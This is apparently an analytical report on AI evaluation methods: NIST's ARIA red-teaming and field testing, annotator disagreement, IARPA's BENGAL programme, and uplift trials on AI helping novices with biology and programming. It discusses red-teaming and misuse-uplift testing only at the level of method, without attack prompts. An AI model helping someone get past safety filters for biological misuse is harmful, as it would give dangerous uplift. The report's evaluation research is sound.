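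Reserving some questions for the final score makes the result of a small benchmark less precise. Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions and keeps 25 for the final score. For a model that always solves half of the wider set of questions and never solves the rest, the standard error is about 10 points, instead of 5 with all 100. If the aim is to compare products rather than to find the most a model can do, it may be better to fix one sensible prompt in advance and use every question.

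Tools can change the score as much as a new model does. In July 2025 xAI reported that, without tools, its Grok 4 model answered about 25 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and about 39 per cent when it could run code and search the internet. Both scores are legitimate but describe different systems, and the one with tools is the better guide if customers will also have them. But an agent that can search may find the answers to a public benchmark online, so CAISI treats internet access as a particularly important decision. The hospital could avoid the problem by letting its chatbot use the dosing tables but not the web.

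### NIST's testbed with withheld data

The AI Technology Evaluation, NIST's programme of tests on hidden data, is one answer to leakage. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all of which require a model to interpret images:

- adjusting quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, with 641 trials
- curating variants in the human genome, with 10,000 trials
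- recognising public safety events, with 3,000 trials.

Each test has its own scoring rule. For quantum dots, NIST uses the mean squared error, so an answer that is off by 4 counts sixteen times as much as one that is off by 1. The genome test uses an average error rate. The public safety test uses a detection cost function, which gives different weights to missed events and false alarms. Suppose one image in a hundred shows an emergency, and a missed emergency counts 50 times as much as a false alarm. A model that misses 10 per cent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary images then scores better than one that misses 30 per cent and raises false alarms on 1 per cent, although it makes about four times as many mistakes overall. NIST's actual weights may differ.

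Anyone who accepts the rules may submit a model, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret. This protection could encourage hospitals or laboratories to contribute data they would never publish. In the early phases, though, NIST will choose new datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so complicated data, such as records from a busy hospital ward, may have to wait.

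NIST warns that results on the testbed's small number of tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, though it hopes that some generalisation will become possible when there are many more. The initial tests do not measure performance on dosing questions or legal contracts. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. Withholding the data does not stop a model from recognising a test, and developers who submit many versions could gradually learn from the scores which changes help.

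Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the test. The Princeton researchers found that τ-bench contained grading errors that penalised agents for correct answers. When they used only tasks with verified grading, nearly all the agents appeared better at predicting their own success. Outsiders could not check for such errors in data that only NIST and the data's provider can see. NIST could retire some of its questions each year and publish them with the models' answers, since leakage doesn't matter once a question is no longer used.

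## Red-teaming and field testing

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, it has no fixed items. Someone red-teaming the hospital's dosing chatbot might try to make it recommend more than the daily maximum of a drug, choosing each message after reading the last answer, so two red-teamers with the same goal will rarely send the same messages.

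Penetration testing, an older practice in computer security, has a narrower target. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* explains that penetration testers attack an application's code and infrastructure, whereas AI red-teamers attack the model's behaviour. A penetration tester at the hospital might try to get into the server that stores the dosing tables. Conventional software also tends to respond the same way each time, so a penetration tester can usually repeat a successful attack exactly, but a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

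In field testing, ordinary people use a system for its intended purpose in realistic conditions, without trying to break it. For example, a nurse might work a simulated shift with a chatbot. Red-teaming cannot replace field testing, because a failure that takes an hour of determined effort to produce might never occur on a ward, and a hurried nurse might cause a failure that no attacker would think of.

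### How ARIA works

NIST launched its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 and listed it among its responses to President Biden's 2023 order, which told the agency to develop guidelines for red-teaming. ARIA is NIST's own research programme, not a project of the consortium. It puts the same applications through scripted testing, red-teaming and field testing. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA does not certify products.

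For the pilot, ARIA 0.1, NIST wrote three scenarios. Each is a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application does | How it can go wrong | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discusses a television series | It reveals a plot twist | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggests meals to suit the user's diet | It recommends a forbidden ingredient | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
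| Pathfinder | Plans a trip | It invents a landmark or an impossible route | False information that a model states confidently |

NIST has used stand-ins for decades. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) cites NIST's speaker recognition tests, which have run since 1996 and use recorded telephone conversations instead of real calls to banks. Stand-ins make a test repeatable and spare testers from handling dangerous material. But a model that does not reveal plot twists may not protect patients' records equally well, since a plot is usually in its training data and the records are in a separate database. NIST planned to check in each round of ARIA how well the scenarios approximate the underlying risks.

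Each scenario has guardrails, which are rules about what the application may and may not tell the user. An application violates them if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. The second condition prevents an application from scoring well by refusing every request.

An evaluation then goes through these steps.

1. Developers give NIST access to their applications over the internet. NIST's interface hides from testers which application they are using.
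2. In model testing, a program sends each application scripted prompts. The pilot had 16, including a request for a hamburger recipe for a vegetarian.
3. In red-teaming, people try to break the guardrails and then fill in a questionnaire. It asks how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded and how much effort it took.
4. In field testing, people first chat with an application about any topic they like. They then use it to find out about a series, plan a meal or plan a trip, and rate the experience.
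5. Trained annotators read the dialogues and label what happened.
6. NIST converts the labels and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

Annotators have to pass a quality test before they start. They are not allowed to guess what a user intended, and NIST does not tell them whether a dialogue came from a script, a red-teamer or a field tester, although an attack is often easy to recognise. They use reference material, such as the plot of the series, to decide whether the application broke a guardrail. They label the application's usefulness in every dialogue, and if it broke a guardrail, they also label the quality of the content, the course of the conversation and the application's style.

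NIST combines the scores in what it calls a measurement tree, with individual labels and questionnaire answers at the bottom and each level summarising the one below. For the Meal Planner application, the annotators' red-teaming scores for eight questions averaged 3.74 and the red-teamers' own answers averaged 3.05, so the red-teaming score was the mean of the two, 3.39. The application scored 2.80 in field testing by the same procedure, except that NIST used the median of the field testers' answers. It scored 6.30 in model testing, which has no users to question. The overall score is the highest of the three, 6.30, so a good result in one kind of test does not offset a bad one in another.

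### What the pilot found

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) is the official report on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues.

The red-teaming was open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled in the online event, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in September and October 2024. For the published scores, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, used answers from only 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. NIST had planned a small pilot, but in its early overview of ARIA it expected field tests to involve several thousand people, so the pilot provides little evidence yet about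 how the public uses these applications.

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. But the kinds of test can be compared within one application. The highest score came from red-teaming for A, from field testing for B and from model testing for C. An evaluator using only scripted prompts would have judged application A almost free of risk. These results support using all three kinds of test.

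The result for application C is weak evidence because its high model-testing scores come from small samples. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the gap between 6.30 and 2.80 may exist because users missed problems that annotators noticed, because the application handles scripted prompts badly, or because the prompts don't resemble real use. Taking the highest score also exaggerates risk when the scores are imprecise. If an application's true risk were 3 in all three kinds of test and each score had a typical random error of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.8.

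The scores for application B show that users and annotators can count different things as failures. Field testers gave it the best possible score, 0, on whether it had revealed spoilers, but found it unhelpful and incomplete. Annotators, who looked at the same kind of dialogue, gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. The scores probably differ because the questionnaire covered only revealed spoilers, while annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld.

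Other results suggest that some of the questions did not work well. In red-teaming, all three applications scored 4.69 for superfluous information, and in field testing they scored 7.41 or 7.42. Three different products are unlikely to score so similarly, and the annotators made only 65 annotations in that category. The weights are also questionable, since stilted dialogue counted as much as breaking a guardrail in the annotators' average.

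NIST acknowledges several limits of the pilot. The scores do not include uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking models by them. The pilot scored only validity and reliability, although the design document planned for four dimensions of risk. After testing was over, NIST decided which questions would count towards the score. In future, it wants to make this decision and set weights for different questions at the design stage. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

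Outsiders cannot rescore the pilot without the dialogues, which NIST had planned to anonymise and release after each round. In June 2026, the programme's resources page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed plans, an agreement and presentation slides but no dialogues.

### When annotators disagree

The most important question in the pilot was whether a guardrail had been broken, and annotators often found it difficult to answer. Four annotators made 964 risk assessments, about two per dialogue. They recorded a violation in 185 assessments and no violation in 445, and answered "unable to determine" in 111. The other 223 have no answer because the annotator had said no, or was unsure, on an earlier question.

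NIST then calibrated the labels by having annotators discuss difficult cases and try to agree. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 dialogues without one, so the share of violations among the clear answers fell from 29 to 18 per cent. Some of the fall may come from which dialogues were included, since the calibrated set is much smaller. Even so, an application's score could depend heavily on how annotators settle their differences.

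One view is that disagreement among annotators is error. Annotators get tired, misread instructions and overlook things, and averaging their labels removes much of that noise. This view is clearly right when the question has a factual answer. For example, an annotator who accepts an application's driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu has made a mistake.

Others argue that disagreement can reveal differences among users. Schwartz and colleagues note that what people consider "helpful" or "harmful" depends on their circumstances, culture and values. In 2023 researchers at Google released DICES, a dataset in which many raters of known age, gender and ethnicity judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations, so that others could look for differences between groups.

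Suppose four people label 100 meal suggestions for coeliac patients as safe or unsafe. Two of them have coeliac disease, and each marks 30 suggestions as unsafe, often because a sauce might contain flour. The other two each mark 10, all of which the coeliac pair also mark. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reflects this difference between the pairs.

| Pair of annotators | Suggestions on which they agree | Kappa |
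|---|---|---|
| Both have coeliac disease | 96 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Neither has coeliac disease | 98 of 100 | 0.89 |
| One of each | 80 of 100 | 0.41 |

For the mixed pairs, chance would produce agreement on 66 of the suggestions (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.41. The average over all six pairs is 0.57. An evaluator who saw only that average might blame the instructions, although each unmixed pair applied its own standard very consistently. Averaging the labels gives a rate of 20 per cent unsafe, which matches none of the four raters' own rates. Requiring three of the four to agree gives 11 per cent, so the vote would discard most of what the people with the disease had noticed.

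If the disagreement were only noise, agreement within each pair would be no better than agreement across pairs. Evaluators can test this, but they need several annotators from each relevant group. Two per group can illustrate the pattern but are far too few to support a conclusion, since two people may happen to think alike. In the pilot, four of the five annotation categories had only two annotators in total.

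NIST takes a position between the two views. According to the design document, annotators look for consensus, and if they cannot reach it, NIST keeps their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. But the measurement tree then averages the labels, so readers see the disagreement only if they examine the bottom level. It would be better to publish a separate score for each group of annotators when the groups differ consistently, and an average when they do not. Deciding which groups to compare is hard, because there are always more ways to divide people than a small study can test.

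### What the annotation task group adds

The consortium's annotation group, which is meant to support a tool kit for ARIA, may have grown out of an earlier proposal. NIST's *ARIA Community Building*, a set of workshop slides on the programme, proposed an "Annotation Design Steering Group" because ARIA's scores rely on human annotations. The group would have two leads from NIST and others, not named, from outside. NIST has not confirmed a connection.

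In the pilot, NIST designed the labelling and supplied the annotators. Consortium members could contribute knowledge that a small team at a measurement agency lacks. Annotators needed to know the plot of a television series to recognise a spoiler, and for a dosing chatbot they would need reference tables and someone who understands them. Members who work with patients or tenants could also identify which groups are likely to judge an answer differently.

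The group could also make annotation cheaper. NIST wants to automate part of the work once it has validated the manual process. An automated annotator trained on majority labels would learn the majority's standard, so the group should decide how to treat disagreement among annotators before it automates anything. It does not appear to have published a tool kit yet.

### BENGAL and its single customer

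ARIA's scenarios are meant to be relevant to many industries, while BENGAL serves only the US intelligence community. The consortium's BENGAL group shares its name and purpose with an IARPA research programme, whose plans are more specific than the four weaknesses NIST listed for the group. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year programme that began in 2026 and covers three topics.

- **Hallucinations and inferences:** finding and reducing false statements while keeping a model's ability to draw plausible conclusions.
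- **Safe information flow:** noticing when someone is combining harmless facts to work out a secret, and making a model "unlearn" sensitive information.
- **Poisoned sources:** getting reliable information out of documents that are biased, incomplete or deliberately false.

Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and IBM lead the research. Los Alamos National Laboratory tests the results, so the researchers do not evaluate their own work.

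Even the definition of an error depends on the customer's needs. Suppose a model reads that two shipping companies share an address and a director, and infers that they have the same owner. An analyst may find this useful if the model labels it as an inference. If the hospital's chatbot inferred a child's dose from the adult dose in the same way, a pharmacist would call it dangerous. A test that rewards plausible inference would therefore suit the analyst but could lead the hospital to choose the wrong product.

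Some of the work should transfer more easily. A hospital also has to stop people from combining harmless facts to identify a patient, since age, ward and a rare disease may be enough.

The customer also influences what researchers leave out. In *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023), IARPA said that applications had to avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". The current programme page omits this requirement and mentions bias only in the sources a model reads, not in its answers. The word "bias" in the group's name therefore describes its present work poorly. IARPA has not explained the change, which could reflect government policy, a narrower budget or a decision about what analysts need most.

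Having a single customer also has advantages, because researchers know who will use the system and for what, and can check whether better test scores go with better analysis. ARIA's designers have to assume that television plots are a good substitute for secrets, while BENGAL's researchers can ask analysts directly. But the public will benefit only if IARPA publishes the methods, and analysts' tasks are likely to be classified.

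So far IARPA has published a description of the programme, its call for proposals and the names of the participants. The programme page lists no papers, data or test results, which is unsurprising in the first year. The contractors may have published related work without mentioning BENGAL. NIST has not explained how consortium members will divide the work with IARPA's contractors.

### Whether red-teaming can be a measurement

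Kennedy and colleagues, who favour more red-teaming, concede that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, made a wider complaint in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024) that AI safety methods are contested and lack scientific validity, citing a letter to NIST from the House science committee.

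The main difficulty is that a failure rate depends on the testers as well as the system. Suppose an expert team succeeds in 40 per cent of its attacks on chatbot A and 20 per cent of its attacks on chatbot B, while a team of beginners succeeds in 8 per cent and 3 per cent. Both teams find B safer. But if A's seller hires the beginners and B's seller hires the experts, the published rates are 8 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, and a buyer who compares them will choose A, the less safe product.

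The result of a red-teaming exercise depends as much on the number of attempts as on the team's skill. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a team that makes 20 attempts has an 18 per cent chance of breaking the system at least once, and a team that makes 300 has a 95 per cent chance. A statement that red-teamers did not break a system therefore means little without the number of attempts.

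Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* adds that two experts who start from the same question can soon end up exploring different subjects. They cover some risks in depth and miss others, which makes it difficult to compare models or even versions of one model. Faculty has a commercial interest in this argument because it has built an automated alternative, but the problem follows from the experts' freedom to explore, which is also what makes red-teaming useful.

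One reply is that red-teaming is for discovery and should not be expected to produce a rate. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's information access division, told GovCIO Media & Research that unexpected findings can inform later evaluations that target them. Kennedy and colleagues describe an example from Singapore, where a red-teaming exercise across nine countries and languages in late 2024 produced data for building benchmarks. This is a good use of red-teaming, but it does not answer the objection to ARIA, which turns red-teaming into a score that determines the overall result.

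Evaluators can also control for differences between testers by having the same people attack every system. In the example, the expert and beginner teams get very different rates, but the gap between A and B is about 1 for both teams on the scale of ability and difficulty used in item response theory. A comparison between systems can therefore be sound even if the rates themselves mean little. It fails if the teams have different specialities, because one may know an attack that works only on A and the other an attack that works only on B.

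Another option is to measure how much effort an attack takes. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety testing company, does this for safes. Its TL-30 label means that a safe's door resisted skilled testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. Testers of AI systems could likewise report how many attempts or hours a team of stated experience needed before its first success. If 300 independent attempts all fail, they could report with 95 per cent confidence that such a team succeeds in less than about 1 per cent of attempts. But anybody can copy a message that defeated a chatbot, whereas opening a second safe takes the same skill as opening the first. The first attacker's effort is therefore a poor measure of the risk once the method is public.

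Under the evaluation protocol *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators set success criteria and describe the uncertainty when they plan an evaluation. Setting the criteria in advance stops a team from deciding afterwards what counts as a failure. For red-teaming, evaluators also have to decide whether people, programs or both will generate the attacks. Too much advance planning would turn red-teaming into a benchmark, so it makes sense to let testers explore freely first and then measure the failures they find with a fixed procedure.

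Another answer, which Kennedy and colleagues prefer, is to use larger and more varied teams. They argue that developers' own teams are often too uniform and rely on the company's categories of harm instead of those that users would choose. Several of these researchers worked for Humane Intelligence, which ran the exercises they describe, and their paper gives no success rates to show whether public teams find more problems. The mix of testers can also change quickly between exercises. For a follow-up at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, the organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA event, so a failure rate from CAMLIS would reflect attacks by unusually successful people.

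ARIA already collects some of the data these proposals need. In its questionnaire, red-teamers report the number of attacks, the number of successes and the effort involved, from very low to very high. The example scores use the reported successes but not the effort. Including effort would be an easy improvement, although testers' own reports are imperfect, and the questionnaire includes a question about whether they could usually tell when an attack had worked.

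Red-teaming had its own area in AISIC, but none of the six task groups that NIST named in May 2026 is devoted to it. The annotation group covers how to label the results of attacks, BENGAL covers attacks on analysts' tools, and the later group on agents may use attacks to test containment. None of them is explicitly tasked with deciding how to describe a red team's skill or which unit of effort to report. The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group could add both questions to its list of gaps. A rule requiring every red-teaming result to include the number of attempts would be an easy first step.

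## Uplift studies and tests in chemistry and biology

A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to explain something dangerous has shown that the chatbot can explain it. That doesn't settle whether the explanation helps anyone, since it may already be in a library book, or may be useless to a person without the skill to act on it. Uplift studies address this question. Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have an AI system and people who do not:

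uplift = average result with the AI system − average result without it

If nurses with the dosing chatbot get 92 per cent of doses right and nurses without it get 85 per cent, the uplift is 7 percentage points. Uplift can be negative if, for instance, nurses accept wrong answers that they would have caught by calculating the dose themselves. A government can use the same kind of study to find out whether a model would help a novice misuse biology, though it hopes to find no uplift.

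### Designing a controlled study

Uplift studies are usually randomised controlled trials, like those used to test new drugs. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI system. If nurses could choose for themselves, those who are good with computers might pick the chatbot, and their better results could be due to their own skill. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statisticians can estimate how large those are likely to be.

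Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people, so that each person does some tasks with AI and some without. Differences in skill between people then affect the results much less, but what someone learns from the AI on one task may improve their unaided work on a later one.

The size of the uplift depends on the comparison group. If nurses get 60 per cent of difficult doses right with a paper handbook, 80 per cent with the internet and 85 per cent with the chatbot, the uplift is 25 percentage points over the handbook and 5 over the internet. In misuse studies the internet is usually the better comparison, because anyone planning harm already has it. Keeping AI out of that comparison group is becoming harder, since search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

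Researchers also need an outcome measure, such as the time a task takes, the share of people who finish it or an expert's score for a written plan. Construct validity is harder to establish in security work because researchers cannot ethically let participants complete the harmful act, so the outcome is always a proxy.

### How a small trial can miss a real effect

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital gives trainee nurses a difficult dosing exercise and counts how many finish it without a mistake. Among all trainees, 30 per cent would succeed with the handbook and 50 per cent with the chatbot, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. The hospital doesn't know these rates, so it tests 20 trainees with each.

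Suppose the result matches the truth exactly, with 6 successes in one group and 10 in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15

The 95 per cent interval extends about twice that on either side, from −10 to +50 points. It includes zero, so the hospital would have to report no statistically significant difference. The table shows how often trials of various sizes would detect the same 20-point uplift.

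| Trainees in each group | Chance of a significant result | Typical margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 per cent | ±30 points |
| 50 | 53 per cent | ±19 points |
| 100 | 83 per cent | ±13 points |
| 200 | 98 per cent | ±9 points |

Small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. With 20 people per group, the gap between groups usually has to reach about 30 points to be statistically significant, so the trials that find a significant effect are mostly those in which chance widened the gap in the chatbot's favour.

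A safety study that misses a real effect can give false reassurance, which a developer has a reason to be content with. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on average and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, only a large effect could have reached significance. OpenAI fairly described the result as at most a mild uplift and called for more research, since the study could not rule out an uplift.

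### Two biology studies with different answers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model a longer procedure. They were randomly assigned to an internet group or to a group with the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

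Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the groups did not differ in training and nobody could drop out of the course because of their group. Participants used their assigned tools only during study hours and on laptops the researchers supplied. People in the model group could switch freely between models, which the researchers had chosen for their scores on relevant benchmarks.

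Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the widest gap, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

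So few people finished that the trial provides little evidence about the full sequence. By the standard formula, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of a 6.6 per cent success rate only about a quarter of the time. It can still rule out a very large effect. The interval for the difference in completion runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to have enabled, say, a fifth of novices to finish.

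*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

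Ten people is a small sample, even if each answers a hundred questions. The thousand answers are not independent, because one careful participant improves a hundred of them, so an analysis that treated them as independent would make the interval too narrow. But the measured effect is so large that the sample size is probably not the main reason the result differs from the laboratory trial's.

A more likely reason is the outcome measure. A language model can answer a multiple-choice question alone, so a novice who copies its answer shows a large uplift without learning anything. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The laboratory trial deliberately included skills that a novice can't copy from a model, such as steady hands and the ability to notice that a sample looks wrong, and its tasks took several days of practical work.

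The computer-based study is useful for judging whether AI helps novices find and apply written knowledge, while the laboratory trial is the better guide to whether they can then do the work. However, the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and leading models have improved a lot since then. When a trial takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, its results will always be about an earlier generation of models.

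### Programmers with and without AI

Ordinary work is easier to study, because researchers can observe the real outcome. In July 2025 the testing organisation METR published a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

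The programmers had predicted that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Many workplace surveys use people's own impressions as the outcome measure, and this result is a strong reason not to.

The 246 tasks made the small number of people less of a problem for precision, but the 16 programmers were unusual in knowing their own code extremely well. In experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, other researchers offered an AI coding assistant to a random selection. Developers with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. The estimate was imprecise despite the large sample because programmers' output varies greatly and many of those offered the assistant did not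 use it.

These results are compatible because one study timed experts on tasks they had chosen, while the other counted the finished work of a mixed staff. NIST has asked how to define and measure AI-driven productivity in different fields, and the two studies show why the definition matters. A manager who counted finished tasks could favor an AI assistant that produced many small, poor changes.

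METR later ran into a selection problem that will probably affect most uplift studies. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people, it estimated that AI saved returning programmers 18 per cent of their time and new recruits 4 per cent, but both intervals included zero. METR did not trust these estimates because some programmers had refused to do part of their work without AI and so did not join, while others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The experiment therefore left out the people and tasks with the most uplift, and probably underestimated the effect.

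### NIST's draft on uplift studies

On 24 November 2026, CAISI published the first public draft of SP 2400-801, its guidance on uplift studies. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The draft addresses the choice of baselines, one of CAISI's open questions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, written by researchers outside government, borrows a framework that social scientists have used since 2002, which divides the validity of an experiment into four kinds. Statistical conclusion validity depends on whether the data show a difference, and the trial with 20 trainees in each group would fail on it. Internal validity depends on whether the AI caused the difference, which random assignment is meant to establish. Construct validity means the same as it does for benchmarks, and external validity depends on whether the result holds for other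 people, tasks and models.

The researchers added a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification. In a later version, posted by the machine learning conference ICML, they turned the principles into 33 guidelines. Each is a requirement with a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence. They drew on software engineering, economics, medicine and psychology, which have long experience with such trials.

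Existing trials differ on several choices that any guide to uplift studies must address, and commenters on NIST's draft are likely to argue about them.

- Evaluators can test a model with or without its safeguards. The laboratory trial switched off the safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. That shows what the model itself can contribute, and what might happen if somebody got past the filters. A developer could reasonably reply that customers never see this version.
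- Participants can receive a lot of training in using AI or none. Four hours is more than most people get, but a determined misuser would practise for much longer. Since the models alone often beat the novices they were helping, better training could raise the measured uplift.
- A real laboratory gives a more realistic outcome than a written test, but it costs far more. If guidance insisted on laboratory trials, only governments and the largest developers could afford them. If it accepted written tests alone, it might greatly overstate the danger.
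- A study needs a rule for concluding that uplift is absent. In drug trials, researchers fix a margin in advance and check whether the whole interval falls inside it. If a government decided that it could tolerate an uplift of up to 10 points in completing the full sequence, the laboratory trial would have met that standard, because its interval ended at about +6. With a limit of 3 points, it would not.

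The choice of margin is the most important of these, and statisticians cannot make it alone. The acceptable amount of extra help to a novice depends on how bad the harm would be and how many people might attempt it. A guide could require evaluators to state a margin before the trial without setting one for them. This would at least prevent them from running a small study, finding nothing significant and declaring the model safe.

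### The Chemical and Biological Security Task Group

It makes sense for the consortium to have a separate task group for chemistry and biology. Few people can judge whether a model's answer about a laboratory procedure would work, so it is efficient to gather them in one place. Evaluators can rarely measure the outcome they care about and must argue about proxies instead. They also handle questions and answers that should not circulate among 280 organisations. These problems are smaller for a group drafting a general testing standard.

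AISIC had such a group in 2024, and its known output is the presentation on misuse at the December meeting in Maryland. In October 2024, the institute that hosted the consortium asked the public for advice on the responsible development and use of AI models for chemistry and biology. In January 2025 it added advice specific to these fields to its draft guidelines on misuse. The institute issued both documents itself, and how much the task group contributed to them is not public.

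The group then lapsed, and NIST did not explain why when it announced the restart in 2026. Probably nobody decided to end work on chemistry and biology in particular, because the whole consortium went quiet after the change of president and the new administration still cared about the subject. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on biosecurity and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones.

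According to NIST, members of the restarted group will tell one another what they have learned about new ways of testing AI that matter for security in chemistry and biology. The task is modest, and NIST has not promised any document from the group. A forum can be valuable if, for example, a university laboratory learns that its planned outcome measure failed in someone else's trial. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the group is doing anything.

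The group could help address the disagreement between the two biology studies by working out which cheap computer-based tests best predict laboratory results. Evaluators would then need laboratory trials only when those tests gave cause for concern. No single developer has enough data for this, and members would need to share only their scores, not any sensitive questions.

### TRAINS, the government-only taskforce

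The US government announced TRAINS, its taskforce for testing the national security risks of AI, on 20 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, its first members included the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, ten Energy Department national laboratories, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Besides chemistry and biology, the taskforce covers nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

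The consortium's group discusses how to test models, while the TRAINS taskforce also tests them. Its members jointly develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. They come from agencies that hold classified knowledge about weapons, so they can compare a model's answers with facts that university researchers may not see.

Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that the future of the taskforce's parent, the AI Safety Institute, was doubtful because the incoming president intended to repeal the order that had created the institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both the institute, renamed CAISI, and the taskforce, TRAINS, survived. NIST still presented TRAINS as a working body in March 2026. Its position after that is less certain, given the administration's plan in October to move senior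 CAISI officials to the White House.

The taskforce can use anything that companies and universities tell the consortium, but these organizations cannot expect to hear what the taskforce finds. CAISI's staff are the obvious people to pass on whatever is safe to share, such as a warning that a certain type of question no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

### How much of a test to publish

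Scientists normally publish their methods so that others can find mistakes, as Princeton's researchers did in a customer service benchmark. California and New York have passed laws that require public reporting of safety evaluations, but readers cannot tell whether a developer passed a hard test or an easy one without seeing any of the questions.

Testers in chemistry and biology still have good reasons for secrecy. A collection of questions on dangerous topics with expert-checked answers could save a misuser time, even if every fact in it is available elsewhere. Published questions may also leak into training data. In most subjects this only spoils the test, but here it could also teach the model material that evaluators hoped it lacked. Results can be sensitive too, because a misuser could use a ranking of how much models help novices to choose one.

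Much of this dispute disappears if a study's design is treated separately from its contents. Secrecy is justified for the questions, answer keys and participants' successful work. Group sizes, the method of assignment, the comparison group, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error do not help a misuser, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit them. The laboratory trial's researchers published all of these details, which lets sceptics calculate how large an uplift the trial could have missed.

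One of several compromises evaluators make over test contents is to publish questions on topics close to the dangerous ones. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a group of academics released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions from which experts had removed sensitive material. Anyone can check the questions, but a model's score measures only knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. Because the questions are public, they can also end up in models' training data.

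Another compromise is to keep the questions private and publish the scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks in the computer-based study, does this. Its designers share the questions with AI developers and selected researchers. They also report how human specialists scored, which gives outsiders some idea of the difficulty. Scale's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is also private. Keeping the questions private protects the material better than a public benchmark does, but the public still depends on the designers to find their own mistakes.

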